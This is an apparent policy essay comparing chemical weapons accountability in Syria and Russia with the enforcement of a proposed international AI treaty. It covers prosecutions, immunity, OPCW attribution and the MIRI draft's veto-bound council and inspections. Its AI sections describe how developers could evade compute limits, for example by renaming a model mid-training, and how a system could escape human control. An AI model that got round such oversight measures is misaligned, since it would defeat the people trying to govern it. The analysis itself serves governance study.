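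The IIIM's consent rule would need to change too. It works in Syria because most providers want the suspects tried. Under an AI agreement, the main provider of evidence would often be the suspect, and a right to refuse consent would give it a veto over its own case. Members would have to agree when they joined that investigators could use the records for certain purposes, such as establishing a breach. The repository would keep everything else confidential.

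Whistleblowers should keep the right to refuse to have their statements used. An engineer who reports a secret training run may be one of the few people who knew about it, so removing their name from the statement might not protect them. The IIIM has a unit for protecting witnesses and asks states to help relocate those in danger. An AI repository would need states willing to take in an American or Chinese engineer against the wishes of their own government, and it would have to find those states before the first whistleblower came forward.

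## Prosecution in national courts

The IIIM's files are useful only if some court can try the suspects. For crimes this serious, the usual choice would be the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. But the ICC can normally act only on crimes committed in a member state or by a member's citizens, and Syria never joined. The Security Council can also refer a country to the ICC. In May 2014 thirteen of its fifteen members voted to refer Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution. The Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression's *Exceptional Chemical Weapons Tribunal Website FAQs* (2023) cite this double veto in arguing for a special tribunal.

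National courts can prosecute without the Security Council's permission. Many countries have some form of universal jurisdiction, which lets their courts try certain grave crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them. Survivors and civil society groups have filed complaints about chemical attacks in Syria in France, Germany and Sweden, and the French case has gone furthest.

### The French case over Ghouta

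In March 2021 a French-Syrian woman and the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression, a human rights group, filed a complaint in Paris. She said chemical attacks had twice targeted her and her family, in Douma on 5 August 2013 and on the city's outskirts on 21 August, the day of the Ghouta attack. French prosecutors had jurisdiction because she was a French national, according to ABC News' *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack that killed hundreds* (2026). This basis is narrower than universal jurisdiction because it requires a French victim, so the other survivors would have needed different legal grounds without her.

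Two investigating judges took over the case. In France, such judges direct the investigation and decide whether a case goes to trial. By July 2025 their file contained dozens of testimonies and hundreds of documents, including declassified intelligence reports and analyses of photos and videos, according to *4 July 2025 Hearing before the Cour de cassation* (2025) by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that had helped prepare the complaint.

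Neither the JIM nor the IIT had investigated the Ghouta attack, so the judges had to determine themselves who was responsible. They found that Syrian military units had carried out both attacks with sarin as part of an offensive, and that the use of chemical weapons depended on a chain of command under the president's direct orders. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court, summarised these findings in its *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025).

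On 13 November 2023 the judges issued four arrest warrants for complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes, and later added a fifth suspect. A French warrant requires serious or consistent evidence that the person probably took part, a much lower standard than for a conviction.

| Suspect | Role under Assad | Warrant | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashar al-Assad | President | November 2023 (annulled), July 2025 | In Russia |
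| Maher al-Assad, his brother | De facto leader of the 4th Armoured Division | November 2023 | No reported arrest |
| Ghassan Abbas | Director of the SSRC's Branch 450 | November 2023 | No reported arrest |
| Bassam al-Hassan | Presidential adviser and liaison with the SSRC | November 2023 | In custody in France |
| Talal Makhlouf | Commander of the Republican Guard's 105th Brigade | 2025 | No reported arrest |

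### Why immunity protected a serving president

France's anti-terrorism prosecutors asked the Paris Court of Appeal to cancel the warrant for Assad, but did not challenge the other three. They relied on personal immunity, which protects serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from foreign criminal courts. It covers both official and private acts, but ends when they leave office. Other officials have only functional immunity, which is limited to official acts but continues after they leave their posts.

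In June 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the warrant for Assad. It reasoned that using chemical weapons on one's own population is not a normal function of a head of state, so his immunity did not cover it. The court also argued, on practical grounds, that Syria would never prosecute its president or waive his immunity, and that no international court had jurisdiction.

The Court of Cassation annulled the warrant in July 2025. Personal immunity applies even to acts outside a leader's normal functions, so the nature of the attack made no difference. The judges found no exception in customary law for crimes against humanity or war crimes. The Security Council had demanded that those responsible for the attacks be held accountable, but the court considered that the Council's resolutions did not affect immunity, and the CWC has no provision on immunity.

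The judges also found that it did not matter whether France still recognised Assad as president. They warned that if immunity depended on recognition, any state, "whether democratic or not", could decide for itself to prosecute a foreign leader.

Mazen Darwish, who heads the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression, called the ruling "a huge mistake" that would encourage other dictators, PBS reported. He has a point, because a leader who is immune only while in power has one more reason to stay there. But the court's concern was realistic. If French judges could order the arrest of a sitting president on their own view of the evidence, Russian judges could do the same to the president of Ukraine. The Court of Appeal was right that no other court could try Assad, but that is an argument for changing the law, which a French court cannot do for other countries.

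The ruling left room for a new warrant. The court assessed the original warrant as of the day it was issued, when Assad was still president. After he lost power in December 2024, he could claim functional immunity at most. On the day of that ruling, the same judges held in the case of Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, that functional immunity does not apply to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. FIDH (2025), a human rights federation that took part in the Mayaleh case, called the decision a landmark. Prosecutors requested a new warrant for Assad three days after the rulings, according to TRIAL International's *Bashar al-Assad and other high-ranking officials*, and the investigating judges issued it the next day.

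### One suspect in custody

Russia's foreign minister confirmed in October 2025 that Assad was living in Moscow, and Russia says it is protecting him on "humanitarian grounds", according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant* (2025). A Syrian official had said that the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, would ask Vladimir Putin to hand Assad over, but neither leader mentioned the request publicly after they met. France has two more warrants out for Assad, over a bombing in Deraa in 2017 and the deaths of two journalists in Homs in 2012. Russia can keep him out of a French court by letting him stay, whereas it needed its veto to keep him from the ICC.

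France could try Assad in his absence if he had been notified and chose not to attend. The trial would test the evidence in public and produce a reasoned verdict, but he would serve no sentence unless Russia handed him over. He could also demand a new trial if he ever came into custody.

Al-Hassan had less powerful protectors. In November 2026 Lebanon's General Security Directorate arrested him on the French warrant just north of Beirut, where he had been living. He landed in Paris on 2 December. The next day he came under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) for complicity in crimes against humanity, according to Euronews' *L'ex-général syrien Bassam al-Hassan mis en examen en France* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Opens Probe into ex-Assad Adviser after Extradition from Lebanon* (2026) reports that he remained in custody. The judges have not yet decided whether to send him to trial.

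Al-Hassan had given CNN an interview in Beirut in 2025, more than a year after the judges issued the warrant, so the main difficulty was probably getting Lebanon to arrest him rather than finding him. That must have been easier once the government he had served was gone. Gornall (2026), in *Could the extradition of a former Assad adviser unlock justice*, suggests that other former officials may no longer be safe in exile. That seems likely for those in countries like Lebanon, but al-Hassan's case is weak evidence about those in Russia.

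### Germany, Sweden and Syria

The same groups filed complaints in Germany in October 2020 and in Sweden in April 2021, covering both Ghouta and the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun. They have kept sending evidence to prosecutors in both countries, but neither complaint appears to have led to charges.

Syria has begun making its own arrests. In July 2026 it detained Ahmad Habib Ali, a former colonel who allegedly managed sarin stocks and supervised the production of about 20 chemical bombs used in 2013 and 2017 (Ynet, *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks*, 2026). He could face charges of murder and participating in the use of prohibited weapons, and possibly of war crimes or crimes against humanity if the evidence supports them (The Jerusalem Post, *Syria arrests former officer on suspicion of overseeing sarin bomb production*). By October the authorities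 had also caught several fugitive air force officers (Hadawe, *Justice delayed, not denied*, 2026).

Damascus also has a court that specialises in crimes of the Assad era, the Fourth Criminal Court (Ibrahim, 2026, *Fourth Criminal Court opens war crimes trial of Samer Haidar, Ali Shamseddin*). On 1 December it held a session in the trial of two former senior officials for crimes against humanity. The charges concern killing children, shelling the city of Deir Ezzor and arresting activists. None of the charges listed in *Damascus court holds trial session for two deposed regime officials* (Hammoud, 2026) involve chemical weapons.

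Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that Syrian prosecutors should not bring chemical weapons charges without a specific incident and evidence. This is good advice, because a weak case against a hated officer might end in a conviction that nobody outside Syria trusts.

No court anywhere appears to have tried or convicted anyone for a chemical attack in Syria.

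### Making a breach of an AI agreement a crime

The French judges could use crimes that already existed in French law, but a forbidden training run would usually fit none of them. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a training run may break a treaty without hurting anyone. States would have to create a new offence before the first breach, since courts cannot fairly punish people for something that was legal when they did it.

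Article VII of the CWC offers a model by requiring every member to pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states. The laws must also cover the member's own citizens abroad, and members must help one another with legal matters. This works against a private group that makes sarin, but it does little when the government itself gives the orders, because the CWC relies on each state to prosecute its own people. Unlike the UN Convention against Torture, the CWC does not oblige other members to try or extradite a suspect they find on their territory.

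MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also relies partly on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. Article IX leaves the penalties to members' own laws, and a footnote raises the idea of extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover such research.

That idea could make a large practical difference. Suppose an official orders a forbidden training run for her government, then retires and travels to Paris. If she has broken only an ordinary criminal law on AI, she can probably still claim functional immunity, because the French ruling removed it only for the gravest international crimes. If the law treats the run as a crime against humanity, she may lose that protection. But many governments would reasonably object to classing a computation that harmed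 nobody with mass murder. A treaty could instead define a separate offence and state that functional immunity does not apply to it. The Court of Cassation accepts that states can limit immunity by agreement, though such a clause would bind only the states that had joined.

The offence also needs a clear definition. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ of these per second in practice, a thousand of them would reach the limit in 29 days. A court can apply a numerical limit like this, but the law would have to count the operations from all stages of training together. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, rename the model and continue training.

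The draft's restrictions on research would be harder to enforce in court. A mathematician who finds a more efficient algorithm may not know whether it counts as progress towards superintelligence, and people should be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison. It would be fairer to keep prison sentences for clear breaches, such as exceeding the training limit or hiding chips from inspectors, and to deal with borderline research through licences and fines. Members should also agree on common wording for the offences, because most extradition treaties apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries.

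### Company staff and state officials

Businesspeople who help with banned weapons can be easier to prosecute than the officials they work for. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used to make mustard gas in the 1980s, and then lived in Iraq for years. He returned to the Netherlands in 2003, and a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Executives and senior engineers at AI companies have even more to lose from prosecution because they travel and hold assets abroad.

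But the suspect's own country may retaliate. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians within days and released them only when Meng went home in September 2021. Lebanon ran no comparable risk with al-Hassan. A small country that arrested the head of an American AI company or a Chinese chief engineer would have to expect similar retaliation. If the treaty obliged every member to carry out such warrants, the arresting government could say that it had no choice, though it might still face retaliation.

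Officials running a secret state project would be much harder to bring to trial. They could stay at home, where their government would be unlikely to prosecute them for following its orders. Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, and the United States would be very unlikely to extradite its own officials for carrying out its policy. Personal immunity would protect the Chinese and American presidents from foreign courts while they were in office, which could be a long time. Assad ruled for 24 years, and China does not limit how many terms its president can serve.

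A government could also move a company's project into a military laboratory and make its engineers public employees. The engineers could then claim functional immunity for their work there, so a treaty removing that immunity would need to cover them as well as ministers.

### Proving who knew

A prosecutor would also have to prove who knew about the breach. At $2 per chip per hour, the 29-day run would cost about $1.4 million, which a manager at a large AI company might approve without telling the chief executive. Some engineers might know only their own part of the computation. Prosecutors would need budget approvals, messages and access logs to show who understood that the total would exceed the limit. Companies usually keep such records, so if investigators got them in time, the link from the order to the act might be easier to prove than it was in Syria.

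Secret intelligence is less useful in court than for sanctions. The US Treasury did not have to show the SSRC's staff how it had identified them, but in a French judicial investigation the defendant has the right to see the case file. If the main evidence came from a spy inside a data centre, a government might let the suspect go rather than expose its source. Investigators would do better to use intelligence to decide where to look, and then find evidence they could show in court.

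### Deterrence and delay

The most serious objection to prosecution is that it comes too late. In the French case, the first suspect entered custody more than thirteen years after the attack, while the training run in the example would take a month. If the resulting system escaped human control, a conviction years later would not restore that control.

This objection applies mainly to prosecutions abroad. If a forbidden run is a crime in the country where it takes place, police can search the data centre, seize the chips and arrest people for the attempt before the run finishes. That could stop a company acting alone, but only if the government wants to stop it.

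The threat of a later trial might influence the people a government needs, even if it does not influence the government itself. A large training run depends on engineers, data centre operators and people who buy chips, and many of them could find other jobs. A Syrian pilot who refused to drop sarin risked his life, whereas an engineer who refused to work on a training run would usually risk only a salary. Even a small chance of prison, or of never being able to travel safely, might lead some of them to refuse.

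Syria provides little evidence on whether this would work. In 2013 a Syrian officer had little reason to expect charges in a foreign court, and the French warrants came ten years after the attack. The threat would also have little effect on some people. Someone who believes that superintelligence will give their country lasting dominance may never expect to face a foreign judge.

The threat of prosecution could also make an accident worse, because a developer who had already broken the law would have a reason to hide the accident. Competition law deals with a similar problem by sparing the first cartel member to confess. An AI treaty could do the same for the first employee or company to report a forbidden run before it was complete. Everyone involved would then have to worry that a colleague might report it first, and inspectors might hear of the run in time to stop it.

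## When the accused state holds the veto: Russia

Assad's government relied on Russia to veto Security Council action, but Russia can veto action against itself. Russia's record is therefore a closer guide to what might happen if the United States or China broke an AI agreement. Since 2018, Western governments have accused Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents in England and Siberia, and of using banned chemicals against Ukrainian soldiers. In all three cases, the OPCW confirmed that a toxic chemical was present, but it has never officially named Russia as the user.

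### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. A police officer also fell ill, and all three survived. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain then asked the OPCW for technical assistance, which any member can request under Article VIII of the CWC.

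Britain asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). An OPCW team collected its own samples, sent them to four laboratories and stayed out of the British police investigation. On 12 April the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification but did not address who had made or used the chemical. OPCW staff did not get the power to name perpetrators in Syria until a vote eleven weeks later.

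On 30 June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess fell ill in nearby Amesbury after handling a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess died, and two days later Britain's ambassador, Peter Wilson, told the OPCW Executive Council of her death (*88th Executive Council session*). OPCW (2018) found that the bottle held the same nerve agent used on the Skripals, 97 to 98 per cent pure. It could not tell whether the two came from the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture.

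Britain relied on its own evidence to blame Russia. It expelled 23 Russian diplomats within ten days, and more than twenty other countries also expelled diplomats, bringing the total to about 150. British prosecutors later charged three men whom they identified as Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

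Russia denied the accusations. It also made the fair procedural objection that Britain had demanded an explanation within about a day, when Article IX of the CWC allows ten. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which was harder to accept because it would have given the suspect a share in running the inquiry. On 4 April the OPCW Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

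Nine days later, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents parked beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Any organization that investigates a great power should expect similar attempts to break into its networks.

The affair did improve the treaty. In November 2019 the Conference agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the CWC's lists of chemicals that members must declare, the first change to those lists. Russia had proposed one of the two amendments, so it was willing to tighten the rules for all members as long as this did not require it to admit a breach.

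### Alexei Navalny, 2020

Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, collapsed on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020. Two days later Russia let him leave for a hospital in Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok in his samples, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance.

In October the OPCW confirmed that Navalny's blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent similar to those added to the CWC's lists the year before. This agent was not listed, but using it on him was still banned because the CWC forbids using any toxic chemical to harm people.

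The 2018 decision that led to the IIT also applies outside Syria. It lets OPCW staff give technical help to a state that is trying to identify who carried out a chemical attack on its own territory. But Navalny had fallen ill in Russia, so only Russia could have asked for that help, and it refused even to open a criminal case. Instead, journalists led by the research group Bellingcat used phone and travel records to identify a team from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that had followed Navalny for years.

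Russia said that its own doctors had found no poison. It invited OPCW experts to visit, but the two sides could not agree on terms, so the visit never took place. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, the procedure Russia had accused Britain of skipping in 2018. Russia replied on time, within two days, but its answer contained almost no information and consisted mostly of questions for Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

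Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021 and died in an Arctic prison three years later. In February 2026 five European governments said laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from his body, and blamed the Russian state.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The third case concerns the war in Ukraine. Police around the world use CS, the common form of tear gas, and the CWC allows it for policing but forbids its use as a method of warfare. The treaty defines riot control agents such as CS as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects come on rapidly and soon wear off (OPCW, 2025). Even brief effects can get a soldier in a trench killed. Ukraine's delegation said in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine to the OPCW* (2024) that Russian troops use such chemicals to drive soldiers out of fortified positions, then attack them with artillery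 and infantry.

The OPCW's first finding concerned an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine samples that Ukrainian personnel had collected and their records of the collection (OPCW 2024). Laboratories found CS in a grenade from a trench and in soil beside it. Further reports followed in February and June 2025, but none of the reports identified who had used the chemical. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as saying that their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

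Ukraine's own count is far larger. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW reported more than 4,950 cases between February 2023 and November 2024, and by November 2026 the total had passed 14,000, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The average rose from roughly 230 cases a month in the earlier period to roughly 380 a month since. Some of the increase may reflect better recording, and the OPCW has checked only a handful of incidents.

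The allegations about chloropicrin are more serious. It damages the lungs, armies used it in the First World War, and the CWC lists it by name. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had used it against Ukrainian troops, and Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such use had become widespread. The OPCW does not appear to have confirmed either claim.

Russia has responded with accusations of its own. It has sent the OPCW about 40 notes in three years alleging that Ukraine uses chemicals, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). In July 2026 its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, gave two dates on which he said Ukrainian forces had fired chloropicrin, the Russian news site Vesti reported. The Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) also accused the OPCW of helping Ukraine to falsify evidence. In September 2026 Tarabrin questioned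 the honesty of the experts who had made four visits to Ukraine. He also used the limits of their mandate as a defence, pointing out that they had still named no culprit (Vesti).

Ukraine has tried to get past those limits. In July 2025 Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW (2025) reminded members that their 2018 decision said perpetrators "should be identified" whenever an attack takes place on a member's territory. Ukraine then ran its own investigation into Illinka. Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* reported that the OPCW circulated the results to all members on 17 November 2026 at Ukraine's request. In the 79-page report, Ukraine blames Russian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) says that the OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards,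 and that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the report. Tarabrin said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

This is the nearest thing to an attribution against Russia that has passed through the OPCW, but it is still the work of one party to the war. Sound handling of a grenade shows that nobody tampered with it afterwards, but does not establish who threw it.

### Sanctions without an OPCW finding

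Western governments did not wait for the OPCW to name anyone. Besides the four intelligence officers whom the EU listed over Salisbury in January 2019, the main measures were these:

| Date | Imposed by | Case | Main targets or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | United States | Salisbury | Exports of security-sensitive goods |
| August 2019 | United States | Salisbury | Loans from international lenders, US banks' purchases of new non-rouble government bonds |
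| October 2020 | EU and UK | Navalny | Six officials and a chemical research institute |
| March 2021 | United States | Navalny | Seven officials, further export limits |
| May 2024 | United States | Ukraine | Three government bodies and four companies |
| October 2024 | UK | Ukraine | The army's chemical defence troops and their commander |
| May 2025 | EU | Ukraine | The same troops and two military research centres |
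| December 2025 | UK | Salisbury | The whole military intelligence service |

A 1991 law required the US sanctions of 2018 and 2019. Once the US government determines that a country has used chemical weapons, it must impose a first set of sanctions, then a second set three months later unless the country gives assurances and admits inspectors. Russia did neither, but the government imposed the second set about nine months late, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on a government's willingness to apply it on time.

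Nothing in this sequence suggests that the sanctions changed Russia's behaviour. Since 2022 Russia has faced much broader sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, so another asset freeze makes little difference. The EU was nevertheless preparing more sanctions listings over chemical weapons in autumn 2026, according to UNN.

### Four lost elections

Russia had held a seat on the OPCW Executive Council since the treaty began, but it failed to win re-election on 29 November 2023. The Conference instead elected Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine to the three Eastern European seats that come up in odd-numbered years. In *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry linked the result to the war and to breaches of the CWC. The region's other two seats come up in even-numbered years, and Russia has stood every year since 2023 and lost each time.

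| Election | Winners for Eastern Europe, with votes | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 46 |

The 2024 figures come from TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*, and Russia's own total from 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*. TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* gives Russia's 2025 total but leaves out Ukraine's victory, which *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025) reports. Ukrinform published the 2026 result.

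Regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance. Eastern Europe could not agree in 2025, so the whole Conference had to choose, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. Russia's neighbours could therefore deny it a seat by refusing to agree on a list that included it and leaving the decision to the Conference, where most states preferred another candidate.

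Russia lost its elected place on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Some people took reports that it "lost its seat" to mean that the OPCW had expelled or suspended it. Unlike Syria between 2021 and 2026, Russia remains a full member of the treaty, votes in the Conference, and can stand for the Council again next year. Losing the election does not imply a finding of guilt, since states may vote against a candidate for any reason.

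Tarabrin complained after the 2026 vote that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats (Vesti). That means at least 14 seats, enough to block a decision of substance. He also has a point about representation, since the treaty reserves one of the region's five seats, as a rule, for the country with the largest chemical industry. But Russia's friends would also need 14 seats to block a decision against Russia, which no longer holds a seat itself.

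The 2026 Conference ran from 23 to 27 November. On the first day, Ukraine asked the OPCW to move from documenting attacks to naming those responsible, Ukrinform reported. The Conference does not appear to have decided to do so, or to begin suspending Russia.

### Why members went no further

The IIT can investigate only Syria, so a team for Ukraine would need a new decision by the Conference. Suspending Russia would first need 28 votes on the OPCW Executive Council. The decision to set Syria a 90-day deadline got 29, and Russia has more diplomatic support than Syria had.

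The election results allow a rough estimate of how the Conference would vote. If the 46 states that voted for Russia in 2026 all opposed its suspension, the other side would need 92 votes. Only 87 states voted to suspend Syria. Poland's 117 votes suggest that 92 is possible, but a government risks much less by choosing Poland for a committee seat than by punishing Russia by name. Many governments that buy Russian grain, fuel or weapons would probably abstain. If the attempt failed, Russia could present the result as an acquittal.

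A challenge inspection would be easier to start, because the OPCW Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, but it would probably find little. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which staff could remove from a laboratory before inspectors arrived. Finding tear gas grenades in a Russian depot would not prove a violation, because Russia may lawfully keep them for its police. Russia could then publicise the clean result and demand an inspection of Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down in return.

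Russia's nuclear weapons protect it from enforcement more than its funding of the OPCW does. Syria gave up its declared chemical stocks under the threat of American air strikes, and no government would make that threat against Russia. Russia pays only about 2 per cent of the OPCW's budget, which richer members could cover if it stopped paying.

Another fear is that Russia would leave the CWC. It quit the Council of Europe in 2022 and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty a year later. If it left, the OPCW would lose its right to inspect Russian chemical plants and to question Russia about suspected stocks. The ban on using chemical weapons would still bind Russia, but the OPCW would be far less able to check compliance.

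### The case for confronting Russia

Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, welcomed Russia's latest defeat with a call for no appeasement, no impunity and no exceptions. A serious argument supports his position. The responses to Salisbury did not prevent the attack on Navalny, and after both, Ukraine began to record thousands of cases on the battlefield. If a member can do all this and keep its full rights, other armies may conclude that tear gas has become an ordinary weapon. Smaller states may also ask why Syria lost its vote and Russia did not. On this view, the OPCW has kept Russia inside the treaty by letting the treaty weaken.

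No one can know whether a harder line would have stopped Russia. A government that accepts enormous losses in a war would hardly give up a useful weapon to recover one vote among the OPCW's 193 members. Suspending Russia might therefore have lost the OPCW its access and achieved very little.

The argument for attribution is much stronger. Naming those responsible would take no rights from Russia, and the IIT has shown that investigators can work without access to the accused state. Russia also seems less likely to withdraw than it once did. It has lost four elections and come under repeated sanctions, yet it still campaigns for a seat, files complaints and hopes for an OPCW visit in 2027. It seems to value the OPCW as a place to accuse Ukraine. Members could offer to investigate both sides' allegations under the same standard, which would be fair to Russia and make it harder for Russia to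 object. Their caution about suspension is understandable, but their failure to create an attribution team looks like a mistake.

### The United States or China as the accused

The OPCW's elections to its Executive Council would be worth copying in an AI body. Russia lost its seat in one without any finding of guilt, and no other penalty in The Hague has worked against it. The United States and China would probably demand permanent seats on an AI body's council. If they got them, the other members would be unable to vote either country off when a dispute arose.

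The OPCW's practice of confirming a fact without naming the culprit would be difficult to repeat under an AI agreement. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent without accusing anyone, but if inspectors confirm that a forbidden training run took place in a government data centre in Nevada or Guizhou, it will be obvious which government is responsible. An accused government would therefore resist the technical finding as hard as Russia has resisted attribution. It would also control most of the evidence. By contrast, Britain and Ukraine had samples from their own territory, and Germany could take samples from Navalny only because Russia let him leave.

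Withdrawal would threaten an AI agreement far more than it threatens the CWC. The CWC could carry on with 192 members if Russia left, but a limit on advanced AI would mean little if either the United States or China, the two leading countries, withdrew. An AI body would also be more exposed to a loss of funding. The United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent under the UN's scale for sharing costs, so a body that used the same scale could lose about a fifth of its income in a dispute with either.

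The United States and China also depend on each other far more than the United States and Russia ever did. They traded nearly 600 billion dollars' worth of goods in 2024, compared with about 36 billion between the United States and Russia in 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trade ties can discourage punishment. After the attack on Navalny, Germany supported sanctions on six officials but let work continue on Nord Stream 2, a pipeline for Russian gas, and stopped the project only in February 2022, just before the invasion. Third countries would hesitate too. More than twenty joined Britain in expelling Russian diplomats after the Skripal poisoning, but most countries trade heavily with both the United States and China, and few would want to choose between them over a computation that had hurt nobody.

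Dependence also gives each side something to withhold, whereas Western governments had little left to withhold from Russia once they had cut most of their trade with it. But a threat to end the whole relationship is hard to believe, because the country that carried it out would suffer too. Small penalties agreed in advance, such as a one-month pause in chip deliveries for refusing an inspection, would be more credible because they would do less harm to the country imposing them.

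## How draft AI agreements handle a violation by a great power

The MIRI draft sets out in detail what would happen if a member broke an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues took much of its enforcement procedure from the CWC, but they let a council make the final decision, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Each would have a veto there, as it already does in the Security Council.

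### A council of two

Under Article III of the draft, the council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that would track AI chips and check how data centres use them. The council could act only by consensus, so either of its two members could block action. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and might take part in the council's discussions, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

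Requiring consensus can make the agreement stricter. Under Article IV, a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, approve it. But if a country has already started a forbidden run, the consensus requirement protects it, because the council cannot penalise anyone until the United States and China both agree.

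The head of the technical body can act without consensus only to lower the training limits in an urgent case. The change takes effect immediately but lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. This power would help if researchers suddenly found a cheaper way to train dangerous models, but it would not stop a government that was already ignoring the old limits.

### From a complaint to a penalty

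Article XI begins, like Article IX of the CWC, with a question from one member to another. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time that the CWC allows. The notes on the draft at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, warn that even five days may be too long. If the answer does not settle the matter, the council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed meetings and suggest a solution. If the council then finds a violation, it can:

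- require more monitoring of the country's AI work, or restrict that work;
- require the country to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

The draft also provides for chips with a remote off switch, which the council could use when it could not verify compliance. But the council can take these steps only by consensus, so the United States would have to vote to give up its own chips. The council could also refer a case to the UN, as the OPCW can, but the accused power would have to agree to the referral and could then veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

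A large data centre could pass the draft's training limit well before the procedure is complete. A thousand H100 chips would need 29 days to reach the limit, but a data centre with 100,000 would pass it in about seven hours. The five days for an explanation and the 24 hours for opening a site to inspectors already add up to six days. However, Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows. A training run a thousand times above the limit would take the same data centre about 289 days, so the council would have months to act if someone noticed the run early.

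That margin depends on algorithms as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years, which is why the draft also restricts research on more efficient training.

### Who can stop an inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled their draft's challenge inspections on those of the CWC, but required council approval before an inspection could go ahead. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW Executive Council stops it. *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow 2016) calls the CWC's kind of system "red light" and the draft's kind "green light". The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, also uses a green light system but does not require unanimity.

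| Agreement | What the council votes on | Votes needed | Fewest members that can prevent the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Stopping the inspection | 31 of 41 | 31 |
| Nuclear test ban | Approving the inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 |
| MIRI draft | Approving the inspection | 2 of 2 | 1, which may be the accused |

Under the CWC, an accused state cannot vote on whether it is inspected, but the draft has no such rule. China could block an inspection on its territory by withholding its agreement, which would give it a veto like the one that protected Syria in the UN Security Council. Blocking the inspection would also be within China's rights under the draft, whereas turning away CWC inspectors violates the CWC. The accuser would be more suspicious after the refusal but could not cite it as a new violation.

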